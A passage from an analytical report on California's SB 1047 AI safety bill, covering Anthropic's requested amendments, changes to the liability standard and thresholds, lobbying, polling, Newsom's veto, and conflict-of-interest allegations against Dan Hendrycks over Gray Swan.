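| Limit enforcement before harm to missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophes | Fines for any violation; court orders only after harm or an imminent threat | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders for any violation | Partly met |
| Consider the protocol's quality when judging "reasonable care" | Protocol must give "reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", with the protocol's quality as a factor | Met |
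| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division oversees developers | No division | Met |
| Let the Government Operations Agency raise the computing threshold | Division can raise or lower it | Agency can raise or lower it | Partly met |
| Remove the pricing rule | Uniform public prices | No rule | Met |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Required | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and broken protocols | Broader protection | Broader protection | Refused |
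| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors need their own complaints process | Contractors can use the developer's process | Partly met |
| Relax the demand for repeatable tests | Specific tests set out before training | Test details recorded before release | Partly met |
| Make clear that outsiders can test a model before its assessment | Unclear | Evaluation allowed | Met |
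| Remove references to perjury | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Signed statements | Met |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations | No exclusion | Duties give way if they conflict with a federal contract | Partly met |
| Remove the catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Included | Included | Refused |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it | Full copy goes to the division | Redacted copy published and sent to the Attorney General, who can request the full one | Partly met |
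| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at any cost | 3 × 10^25 FLOP and more than $10 million | Partly met |
| Secure a dangerous model's weights instead of deleting them | Courts can order deletion | No mention of deletion or of securing weights | Partly met |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

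By this count, the legislature met five of Anthropic's requests, partly met eight and refused four. Others had asked for some of the same changes. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained about criminal liability in June, and start-ups had objected to the pricing rule. But in a statement quoted by Pluribus News, Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" that Anthropic had proposed.

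### What the Attorney General could still do

Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred, though the state could ask a company to stop something dangerous. The final text was stricter than that, since it allowed fines for harm of any size or for an imminent threat.

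The rule on court orders, unlike the rule on fines, became broader. Under the July version, a court could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The final text dropped that condition and let the Attorney General ask for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Calvin called this a simplification, because California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He was probably right that judges would not have granted them freely. But the state could still have gone to court over a weak protocol before anyone was hurt, which Anthropic had wanted to prevent.

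The change to the perjury clause was smaller than it sounded. Critics had warned that a developer could go to prison for an honest mistake in its paperwork, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and Brookings, a think tank, listed the warning among the misrepresentations of the bill. Calvin said the new statements of compliance would fall under existing law on giving false documents to a public agency, so an executive who lied might still have been breaking that law.

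Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that civil penalties for false statements had replaced criminal ones. But in the final text, the bill's own fines for developers required harm or an imminent threat, even for lying. Only auditors could be fined for a knowing misrepresentation that caused no harm. Anthropic had named false statements as one of the few things the state should police before any harm occurred, so the bill was arguably softer on this point than the company had asked for.

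### Did "reasonable care" lower the standard?

In July, the bill still required a developer's protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks, and to name tests and results that would provide the same assurance about the finished model. The final text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which Calvin defined as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

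A developer can act with care and still be unable to give much assurance, because assurance depends on how confident it can be about the result. Suppose a company runs every test experts know of to find out whether its model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and the results are ambiguous. Its protocol might well have failed the July standard, which required assurance, but it would probably have met the August one, which required care.

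Brookings similarly concluded that the new standard was likely to be less rigorous but more legally certain, because "reasonable assurance" had probably demanded more than reasonable care, while courts have hundreds of years of precedents on reasonable care. The certainty is easy to exaggerate, because those precedents are about people such as drivers and doctors, and no court had decided how a careful frontier AI developer behaves. The four factors in the final text would have given judges a starting point. Earlier versions had left similar factors to the Frontier Model Division's model jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could have declined to adopt.

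The new wording also affected less of the bill than the publicity suggested. "Reasonable assurance" had applied to the protocol and its tests, while the July text already required only "reasonable safeguards" and "reasonable measures" for other precautions. The ban on releasing a model still depended on whether it posed an unreasonable risk, not directly on how careful the developer had been.

But the amendments made another change to the release ban. The July version barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text changed this to "will cause or materially enable". Many powerful models can contribute to a disaster in some way, so "will" is considerably narrower. Calvin explained "materially" with the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily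 have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible.

California's Civil Code already makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, a rule the Senate Judiciary Committee had cited in its April analysis. "Ordinary care" means essentially the same thing as "reasonable care," the bill's general standard after August, so AI developers arguably had to meet that standard anyway.

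Courts had not settled when a developer is responsible for a stranger's misuse of its model. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) counted it as a benefit that the bill made clear that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse. Ordinary negligence law also does not require a company to write a safety plan, publish it, hire an auditor or report a theft within 72 hours. It mostly works through lawsuits by people already injured, who have to prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury. The amendment therefore lowered the standard of care roughly to the level of existing law, but developers would still have had to do a good deal that existing law did not require.

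### A $150 million model and a $12 million fine-tune

Suppose one developer spends $150 million on computing to train a model, and a second firm spends $12 million on computing to fine-tune it. Whether the second firm is covered depends on the price of computing.

If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, the first developer has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its model is above both main thresholds, so both the June and August texts cover it. The second firm has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the 3 × 10^25 that either text required, so it has no duties as a developer. The second firm's version counts as a derivative of the original, so the first developer has to allow for such modifications in its protocol and tests.

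If computing costs 40 percent as much, a dollar buys 2.5 × 10^18 operations and the second firm's $12 million buys exactly 3 × 10^25, so the firm becomes the developer of a new covered model under both texts. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, also read the final text as requiring a fine-tuned model to pass both the computing test and the cost test. The drafting was confusing enough that Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, applied the 3 × 10^25 minimum to derivatives, although the bill used it to separate new covered models from derivatives.

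The new $10 million threshold makes no difference to this firm. It would have mattered only once computing fell to about a third of the first price, so that 3 × 10^25 operations cost less than $10 million. The $10 million threshold also limited what the state could do from 2027, when officials would have been able to lower the computing threshold for fine-tuning. The June text would have let them lower it far enough to cover a firm that had spent $1 million, but the August text ruled out covering anyone who had spent $10 million or less.

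Anthropic's version would have helped the second firm more. Its threshold would have been ten percent of $150 million, or $15 million, so a firm spending $12 million would have been exempt regardless of the price of computing.

The next table shows what a covered developer would have had to file, and the largest fines.

| | June text | August text |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Full copy to the Frontier Model Division | Redacted copy published and sent to the Attorney General |
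| Compliance | Certificate under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of release and then yearly | Signed statement to the Attorney General, on the same schedule |
| Safety incidents | Report to the division within 72 hours | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | From 2028 | From 2026, with a redacted report published |
| Largest fine for the first developer | $15 million, then $45 million for each later violation | The same |
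| Largest fine for the second firm, if covered | $1.2 million, then $3.6 million for each later violation | The same |
| When a fine is possible | After any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |

The fines for the second firm apply only if a court counts just the firm's own computing. Both texts based the fine on the computing "used to train the covered model", which could also include the original training. In that case the maximum would be $16.2 million for a first violation and $48.6 million for each later one.

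Under the June text, the first developer would have risked a $15 million fine if it never handed over its protocol. Under the August text, it would have risked a fine only if the failure led to harm or an imminent threat, though a court could have ordered it to comply. Under either version, the state could also have sued for damages, which might have been far larger than the fines after a catastrophe.

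### How each side described the result

Calvin presented the amendments as improvements to a bill that had been "light-touch, common-sense legislation" from the start. He credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, but did not mention Anthropic. Wiener was more direct about the source of the changes. He told Pluribus News and other outlets that they left out some of what Anthropic had asked for, but that he believed they dealt with its "core concerns" and those of many others in the industry.

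On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about "halfway" between the original and the version the company had suggested. Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but "we are not certain of this." Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign it. He wrote that AI might make serious misuse possible within one to three years, and that Congress would probably not act in time.

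He saw the most value in making companies adopt protocols and tell the truth about them. Some companies still had no protocol, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. He also thought the threat of liability would push companies to spend more on safety research.

His remaining worries were mostly about enforcement. He was concerned about injunctions and about the auditors, who would check whether a developer had taken reasonable care and so might judge its protocol before any harm had occurred. Identity checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules still bothered him, though he thought companies could manage these if the state was sensible. He blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition, writing that they had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late.

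Anthropic was harsher about SB 1047 in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, and wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That phrase fairly summarizes the company's complaints in July 2024, but it poorly describes the final text of SB 1047, which let developers choose their own tests and safeguards and only required them to consider the state's guidance.

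The amendments did not win over the bill's other main opponents. Some Democrats in Congress had written to Newsom against the bill on 15 August. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) sent a second letter, to the Speaker of the Assembly, on 19 August. They acknowledged that the bill now had more "flexibility and clarity", but still saw "substantial problems" with its approach. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto on 22 August, calling the requirements premature and a duplication of federal work. Amending the fines or the standard of care could not have met that objection, because the chamber did not want California to pass such a law yet.

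### Was the bill gutted?

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, thought the amendments had watered the bill down, but said the bill's framework for holding developers liable was "still intact". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the amendments changed how the bill would be enforced much more than what it required developers to do.

The argument that the changes gutted SB 1047 rests on the fines. The bill was supposed to prevent disasters, and a fine imposed after a disaster comes too late to do that. The fines were also small compared with the harm. The developer of a $150 million model would have faced at most $15 million for a first violation, while some of the bill's categories of harm began at $500 million. Damages could have made up the difference only if the company had the money. A large company such as Google might have feared having to pay them, but a start-up that had spent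 everything on one model would have had much less to lose.

However, the amendments left developers' main duties in place, including the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. The public would have been able to read the protocols, which under the July version would have gone only to the state. Outside audits would have started two years earlier, under binding rules. The enlarged Board of Frontier Models would have had a seat for an expert in AI safety. The exclusion for publicly available information also became narrower, so a developer could still have been in breach if its model combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon.

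The stronger view is therefore that the bill's core survived, although removing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill more than its sponsors admitted. Calvin said that the division's three most important tasks had moved to the Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. But the July version would also have required the division to review every developer's certificate each year, publish a summary of its findings and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Under the final text, the paperwork would go to the Attorney General, but no one in the state government would have to read it.

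## How was the bill fought over, and why was it vetoed?

The August amendments won over Anthropic but few other opponents. The Assembly looked likely to pass the bill anyway, so both sides turned to Governor Newsom.

### Scientists, Elon Musk and Hollywood

The sponsors' most prestigious supporters wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses on 7 August. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed that it had no licensing system and did not require companies to get a government agency's permission to train a model. On the day of the Assembly vote, Senator Scott Wiener published a press release in which Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth" and Wiener himself called the bill "light touch".

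Hinton and Bengio's support made it harder to claim that the bill's backers did not understand the technology. But experts were divided. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI. He feared that companies would stop publishing their models and that start-ups relying on them would "just die", the journalist Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*.

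Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly voted. Opponents had portrayed it as an attack on progress by Democrats who liked regulation, a description that did not easily fit Musk. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, who also advised Musk's company xAI on safety, wrote in Time that he and Musk had discussed the bill days before the endorsement, according to The American Prospect. Musk had publicly insulted Wiener in July, so the endorsement was not a favour to him.

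The bill's Hollywood supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which wrote to Newsom mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs, according to Astral Codex Ten. A later open letter from artists, many of whom Encode Justice had recruited, focused more on catastrophic risks. By late September the sponsors counted more than 180 artists as supporters and were offering journalists interviews with Mark Ruffalo and Sean Astin.

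These numbers come from *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a response to the veto by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. It also lists more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, most of which opposed the bill or stopped short of endorsing it. Almost no unions had backed the bill in April, but the sponsors could now name the Service Employees International Union and the California Federation of Labor Unions. The sponsors said that more than 4,000 people had called the governor's office that month to ask him to sign. Less convincingly, they counted "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition, a figure from a poll that the CAIS Action Fund had commissioned in May.

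### Investors, technology companies and trade associations

The loudest opponent was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Wiener wrote to the firm in July about its public comments. In its reply, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called his intentions laudable but said the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology.

Lovely plainly favoured the bill, but he correctly identified three problems with the firm's claims about it. The firm said developers would have to certify that their models "cannot be used to cause harm", but the text at the time required only reasonable assurance. It also said the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI, though the Assembly had already limited that rule to copies under the developer's control. And it presented itself as the defender of "little tech", though the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to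 train.

LeCun argued, more convincingly, that a start-up that never trained a large model could still suffer if Meta decided that publishing one was too risky. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warned that small businesses might lose open-source tools that helped them compete with larger rivals. Neither LeCun nor the Chamber showed that Meta would stop publishing its models, but the sponsors could not answer their argument just by pointing to the $100 million threshold.

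After the veto, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told Fortune (2024) that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said.

Google and Meta openly opposed the bill, and OpenAI joined them in August. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter of national security and that the federal government should regulate them. It also argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", as quoted by the law firm Linklaters. But the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it just by moving its offices to another state.

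Microsoft's position is less clear. Local News Matters (2024) grouped it with the bill's opponents and mentioned its long letter to lawmakers, but a Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law.

Trade associations sent Newsom several letters asking for a veto. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced one before the Assembly voted. SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) followed two days later on behalf of groups representing thousands of companies. In a joint letter with other groups, NetChoice (2024) acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but said no amendment could fix its main fault, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Newsom later gave a similar reason for his veto.

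### The members of Congress

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised their letter, and Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna were among the signatories. They wrote that the bill was skewed towards "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", as quoted in Roll Call (2024). Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called their intervention in a state bill "an admittedly unusual move". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, came out against the bill the next day. The American Prospect could find no earlier case of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill.

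Lofgren and Eshoo made their case more fully in the letter that House Science Committee Democrats published on 19 August. They argued that researchers had not yet developed reliable standards and tests for dangerous AI, so California lacked the evidence for such a restrictive law. They preferred to prevent chemical and biological attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They also feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulators.

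They also argued, less convincingly, that if California restricted the release of a dangerous open model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could download it. That was true of a foreign developer with no business in California, but the bill would have covered Meta wherever it published.

The two members supported parts of the bill, including CalCompute, the whistleblower rules and the new requirement to publish safety information. They pointed out that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws when others in Congress wanted to override them, but they thought the federal interest in AI was too strong for a state law.

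Replying for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi expressed surprise that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would obstruct a state that was trying to act. This was a good answer to the argument for waiting for Congress, but it did not address whether reliable tests existed.

### What the lobbying filings show

California's lobbying reports do not show how much either side spent on SB 1047. Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying from July to September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023, according to CalMatters (2024). Amazon reported about $918,000 and Meta nearly $366,000.

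Most of Google's money, $9.75 million, went to two organisations that advertised against bills to make technology platforms pay for news. The remaining amount, about $950,000, covered everything else in a filing that mentions more than 30 bills. Wiener said that Google's lobbying on SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company had campaigned more online.

CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 in 2024, its first year of lobbying the state. Andreessen Horowitz spent a record $300,000 in 2025, so it must have spent less than that in 2024. These are modest sums for companies of their size. Spending is also a poor measure of influence, since Anthropic first reported lobbying expenses in 2025, a year after its letter led to many of the August amendments. CalMatters gave no figures for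 the three sponsors, so it is unclear from its reports which side spent more.

### How the polls got different answers

Both sides commissioned polls. The CAIS Action Fund paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), and the California Chamber of Commerce paid for Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). Economic Security Project Action, the parent group of the bill's third sponsor, commissioned *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) from YouGov. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, agreed the wording of another poll with Dean Ball, one of the bill's main critics, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

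| Commissioned by | Dates in 2024 | Sample | What the question told people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS Action Fund | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters in California | Dangers and safeguards; no case against | 77% support |
| California Chamber of Commerce | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters in California | A new agency, fines and lost jobs; no case for | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| Economic Security Project Action | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationally | Nearly the same as the CAIS Action Fund's question | 78% support, 12% oppose |
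| AIPI, with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters in California | The main provisions and both sides' arguments | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The CAIS Action Fund's question described companies testing their most powerful systems and adding "reasonable safeguards" if a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons. It mentioned no costs or objections, and few people would oppose a proposal described that way.

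The Chamber's pollster first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. The pollster then told them that a new agency would decide how companies could develop AI, and that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The question did not mention safety. The bill still included a new state office that week, but only a company that had spent more than $100 million on training a model could face fines that large. A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Even with this wording, fewer than half of the respondents were opposed, and 26 percent were neutral.

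The polls had different samples, dates and answer options, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But it probably explains most of it. Economic Security Project Action used almost the same question as the CAIS Action Fund, four months later and across the whole country, and the result differed by one percentage point. (When it asked whether Newsom should sign the bill, 80 percent said yes, but that question had no "not sure" option.)

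The question that Ball helped write mentioned safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It included the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Support was close to what AIPI had found on its own, which was 59 percent in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July and 65 percent in its *Poll* in early August.

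This is the best evidence that most Californians would have backed the bill after hearing both sides, but their support was not very firm. In the same survey, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters' arguments after hearing a longer debate, but only 48 percent sided with them after hearing which well-known people were on each side.

The polls' results on who should regulate AI also seemed to conflict, but someone could prefer a federal law and still accept a state one if Congress did nothing. In the Chamber's poll, people preferred federal policy to state policy by 51 to 25 percent. In the poll with Ball, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, while 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

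### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected most strongly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

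Newsom's next objection was about evidence. He wanted rules that drew on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how they are developing. He mentioned guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing and the state's own studies of threats to critical infrastructure. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI experts had helped to craft it. Their involvement shows only that experts supported the bill. Wiener could have argued instead that the bill would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted, because it would have required developers to record their tests and report safety incidents.

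Finally, Newsom wrote that regulation had to keep pace with the technology. The bill's adjustable computing thresholds would have helped with this, but its $100 million cost test would not.

Newsom rejected some of his allies' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". OpenAI and Lofgren had both argued that AI safety was a federal matter, but Newsom said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Lofgren still praised the veto, and repeated her argument for federal action in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

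Wiener complained that the message criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed these comments while he could still change the text.

### Did the size threshold miss the real danger?

Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous. The bill had left out the lower threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models, and since June it had lacked the performance test that would have covered efficiently trained models.

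The sponsors accepted these gaps because developers could apply a computing threshold before training and the cost test spared small companies. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would cover only rich companies, and that supporters had gladly given them. Newsom was therefore objecting to something many of the bill's critics had wanted.

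The gaps in SB 1047 were a reason to pass another law for small, specialised models, which the bill would not have prevented. They justified a veto only if the bill would have made people careless about smaller models or done more harm than good. Newsom suggested both but gave no evidence for either.

Rules based on how AI is used, which Newsom seemed to prefer, make sense for many everyday risks. A small model that helps run a hospital may need closer supervision than a large one that answers customers' questions. But such rules do little to prevent deliberate misuse. Alexander imagined Meta publishing a model and al-Qaeda fine-tuning it for terrorism. Al-Qaeda would not obey a Californian rule about how to use AI, so the state would have to impose requirements on Meta before it released the model.

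Newsom was partly right about "basic functions", because a developer would have had the same duties even if it sold its model only for writing emails. But as the blogger TheZvi pointed out, those duties applied to the model as a whole. A shop that used the model for customer service would have had none of them.

The sponsors had the stronger argument here. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which again used 10^26 operations to define the most advanced models but placed lighter duties on their developers. He evidently did not object to a size threshold in itself.

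### Did he have other reasons?

Many supporters doubted Newsom's stated reason for the veto. TheZvi did not believe that Newsom would have signed a stricter bill covering small models, and noted that weeks earlier the governor had worried publicly about a "chilling effect" on the industry. Dean Ball was the only person he found who took even part of the veto message at face value.

That earlier remark is the best evidence of Newsom's motives, since he made it himself. In his veto message, he also warned against holding back innovation. He may have thought the bill would hurt an important Californian industry but emphasized an objection that made him sound tougher on AI.

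Opponents also hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom. The American Prospect, citing Fast Company, reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney to lobby for a veto. Newsom had attended Kinney's birthday party during the pandemic, breaking the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, hired another lobbyist close to the governor. These reports are good evidence that opponents could reach Newsom, but they do not show what the lobbyists told him or whether it changed his mind.

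The evidence about donors is much weaker. Alexander suggested that Newsom owed favours to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and had "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander relied partly on anonymous supporters of the bill and admitted that he did not fully understand why Conway opposed it. He thought something similar "probably" applied to two other investors, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. TheZvi also mentioned Newsom's presidential ambitions, but only as a possibility.

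Google gave $107,500 to Californian politicians on 13 September, while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. CalMatters reported that the money went to 39 legislators, who had already voted on the bill, and to the lieutenant governor, who had no say in the veto.

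## Did the sponsors stand to profit from the bill?

Supporters of SB 1047 suspected that investors had lobbied Newsom to protect their own money. Opponents had made a similar accusation in July against Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. While CAIS's lobbying arm was sponsoring the bill, Hendrycks was a co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI models.

The sponsors were non-profit organisations with no shareholders, and the bill gave them no money. Most of CAIS's funding came from grants. The accusation was about Hendrycks's own finances.

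### What Pirate Wires alleged

Gray Swan launched publicly on 16 July 2024 with two products. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI model to find its weaknesses, and Cygnet is a language model built to resist such attacks. By the next day, Hendrycks was answering people who said he had a conflict of interest. Pirate Wires (2024) set out the accusation at length on 19 July.

The article said Gray Swan had developed its tools in secret while Hendrycks promoted the bill. He testified for it on 2 July, two weeks before the launch, so legislators were unlikely to have known about the company unless he told them, and the article did not say whether he did.

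Pirate Wires argued that Hendrycks could gain both money and power. The bill would require developers to test their models and let outsiders check their compliance, and his company, Gray Swan, could sell them the tools. If those tools became the accepted way to show that a model was safe, Gray Swan would in effect set the industry's standards.

The magazine also mentioned Gray Swan's contract with the British government, worth about £129,000 and partly for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It said this put the company in a good position to promote a similar law in Britain. But the contract also shows that a government was buying this kind of testing without a law like SB 1047.

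The magazine later corrected its claim that the Frontier Model Division could designate outside auditors. The claim would have been nearly right in June, when the bill had the division accrediting auditors, but the 3 July version had dropped accreditation. The correction said that the bill "allows" third-party audits, but the bill required them.

### Hendrycks's reply and the divestment

Hendrycks replied that the bill called for the kind of audit an accounting firm such as PwC carries out. The auditor would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not whether the testing had been good enough. He also wrote that Gray Swan did not intend or plan to offer the audits in the bill, and that he was not involved in any such work there or elsewhere.

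Pirate Wires called these comments "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". It complained that he had described himself as an adviser when Gray Swan's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", and that he had not ruled out offering audits. Its better point was that Gray Swan could profit from audits without carrying them out, because an accounting firm would need data about the model, which a tool like Shade could collect.

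In its 25 July response, Gray Swan (2024) took no position on SB 1047 and said its business model did not depend on the bill. It also said it was not an "AI compliance auditing company" and would not become one, a firmer promise than Hendrycks had made. To avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict", Hendrycks had decided to give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

He made that decision within nine days of the launch. But the statement did not say how large the stake was, who would receive it, or when. Gray Swan also promised only that it would not design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. Customers could still have used Shade for the tests the bill required of developers, which were separate from the audits.

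### Did he give up $20 million?

In his account of the campaign, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company equity after "trolls" tried to discredit him. After readers questioned this, Alexander added a footnote correcting it and saying that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount". The $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's xAI, which Hendrycks said he had turned down.

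The figure therefore does not concern Gray Swan. It is Hendrycks's own claim about shares he never owned. Neither Gray Swan nor Pirate Wires put a value on the stake he did own.

Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in 2023. He told TIME that he took a $1 annual salary and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest. The arrangement was still in place in April 2025, according to *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI.

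This is good evidence that he was not trying to get rich from AI safety, but it makes his stake in Gray Swan harder to explain. He had evidently seen the problem with owning part of an AI company while running a safety charity, yet he kept a stake in a smaller one whose products were much closer to the subject of his bill.

Hendrycks's role at xAI raises a different concern, because advising Musk gave him access and influence even without shares. Musk's endorsement was valuable to the sponsors. It is less clear what xAI would have gained from the bill, since it would have had the same duties as its competitors if it trained a large enough model.

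In November 2024, after the veto, Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels the data other companies use to train their models. He joked that the job paid $12 a year, 12 times as much as xAI, according to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. He had no equity there either. He said that "we" had been working with Scale AI on research and model evaluation over the past year, a period that includes most of the campaign for SB 1047. A company that evaluates models might have benefited from a law requiring tests, but there is no sign that Hendrycks would have shared in the benefit.

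### How the audits became compulsory

Gray Swan's critics focused on the bill's audit clause, so it matters who asked for the clause. Analyses by two committees and the later versions of the bill show how it expanded.

| Date in 2024 | What the bill required | What was happening with Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Audits of the safety protocol, by third parties "as appropriate"; optional accreditation for auditors | Not yet launched |
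| 20 June | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | Not yet launched |
| 3 July | Yearly independent audits, without state accreditation | Hendrycks had testified the day before |
| 16–25 July | No change | Launch, accusation and decision to divest |
| 19–22 August | Yearly audits from 2026, with a redacted report published | Hendrycks had announced that he would give up his stake |

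Under the spring version of the bill, a developer could largely decide for itself whether to have an outsider check its work. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill but did not sponsor it, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that this was too weak and that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It wanted the bill to require audits, either by the Frontier Model Division or by firms the division had certified.

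The Senate committee's staff were sympathetic and suggested that Wiener might authorise or require audits by the government or accredited firms. They wrote that independent audits "may be critical" because the subject was so technical.

In June the Assembly Privacy Committee made audits compulsory. Its analysis describes this as the committee's own amendment and does not mention any request from the sponsors. That version of the bill would have given auditors a great deal of power, since from 2028 developers would have needed an auditor's certificate to release a covered model.

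In the final version, the California Legislature tightened the timing by moving the start to 1 January 2026 and requiring a yearly audit. But it gave auditors less power, because a bad report would not in itself have stopped a developer from releasing its model.

It is unclear who asked for the earlier date. If the sponsors did, Hendrycks probably had less to gain by then. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists no amended version between 3 July and 19 August, so the change reached the printed bill more than three weeks after he announced the divestment. But the negotiations may have started earlier, and Gray Swan had not said when he would give up his stake.

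The sponsors might also have encouraged the committee in private. But the earliest text, on which they probably had the most influence, had the weakest audit rule. If they had designed the bill to create a market for auditors, they would hardly have started with optional accreditation and audits "as appropriate".

The Assembly committee's interest in audits also outlasted the row over Gray Swan. It wanted them in SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of the later text, notes that amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. (Newsom signed two bills on AI audits and assessments in September 2026, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026).)

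### Would the bill have made Gray Swan more valuable?

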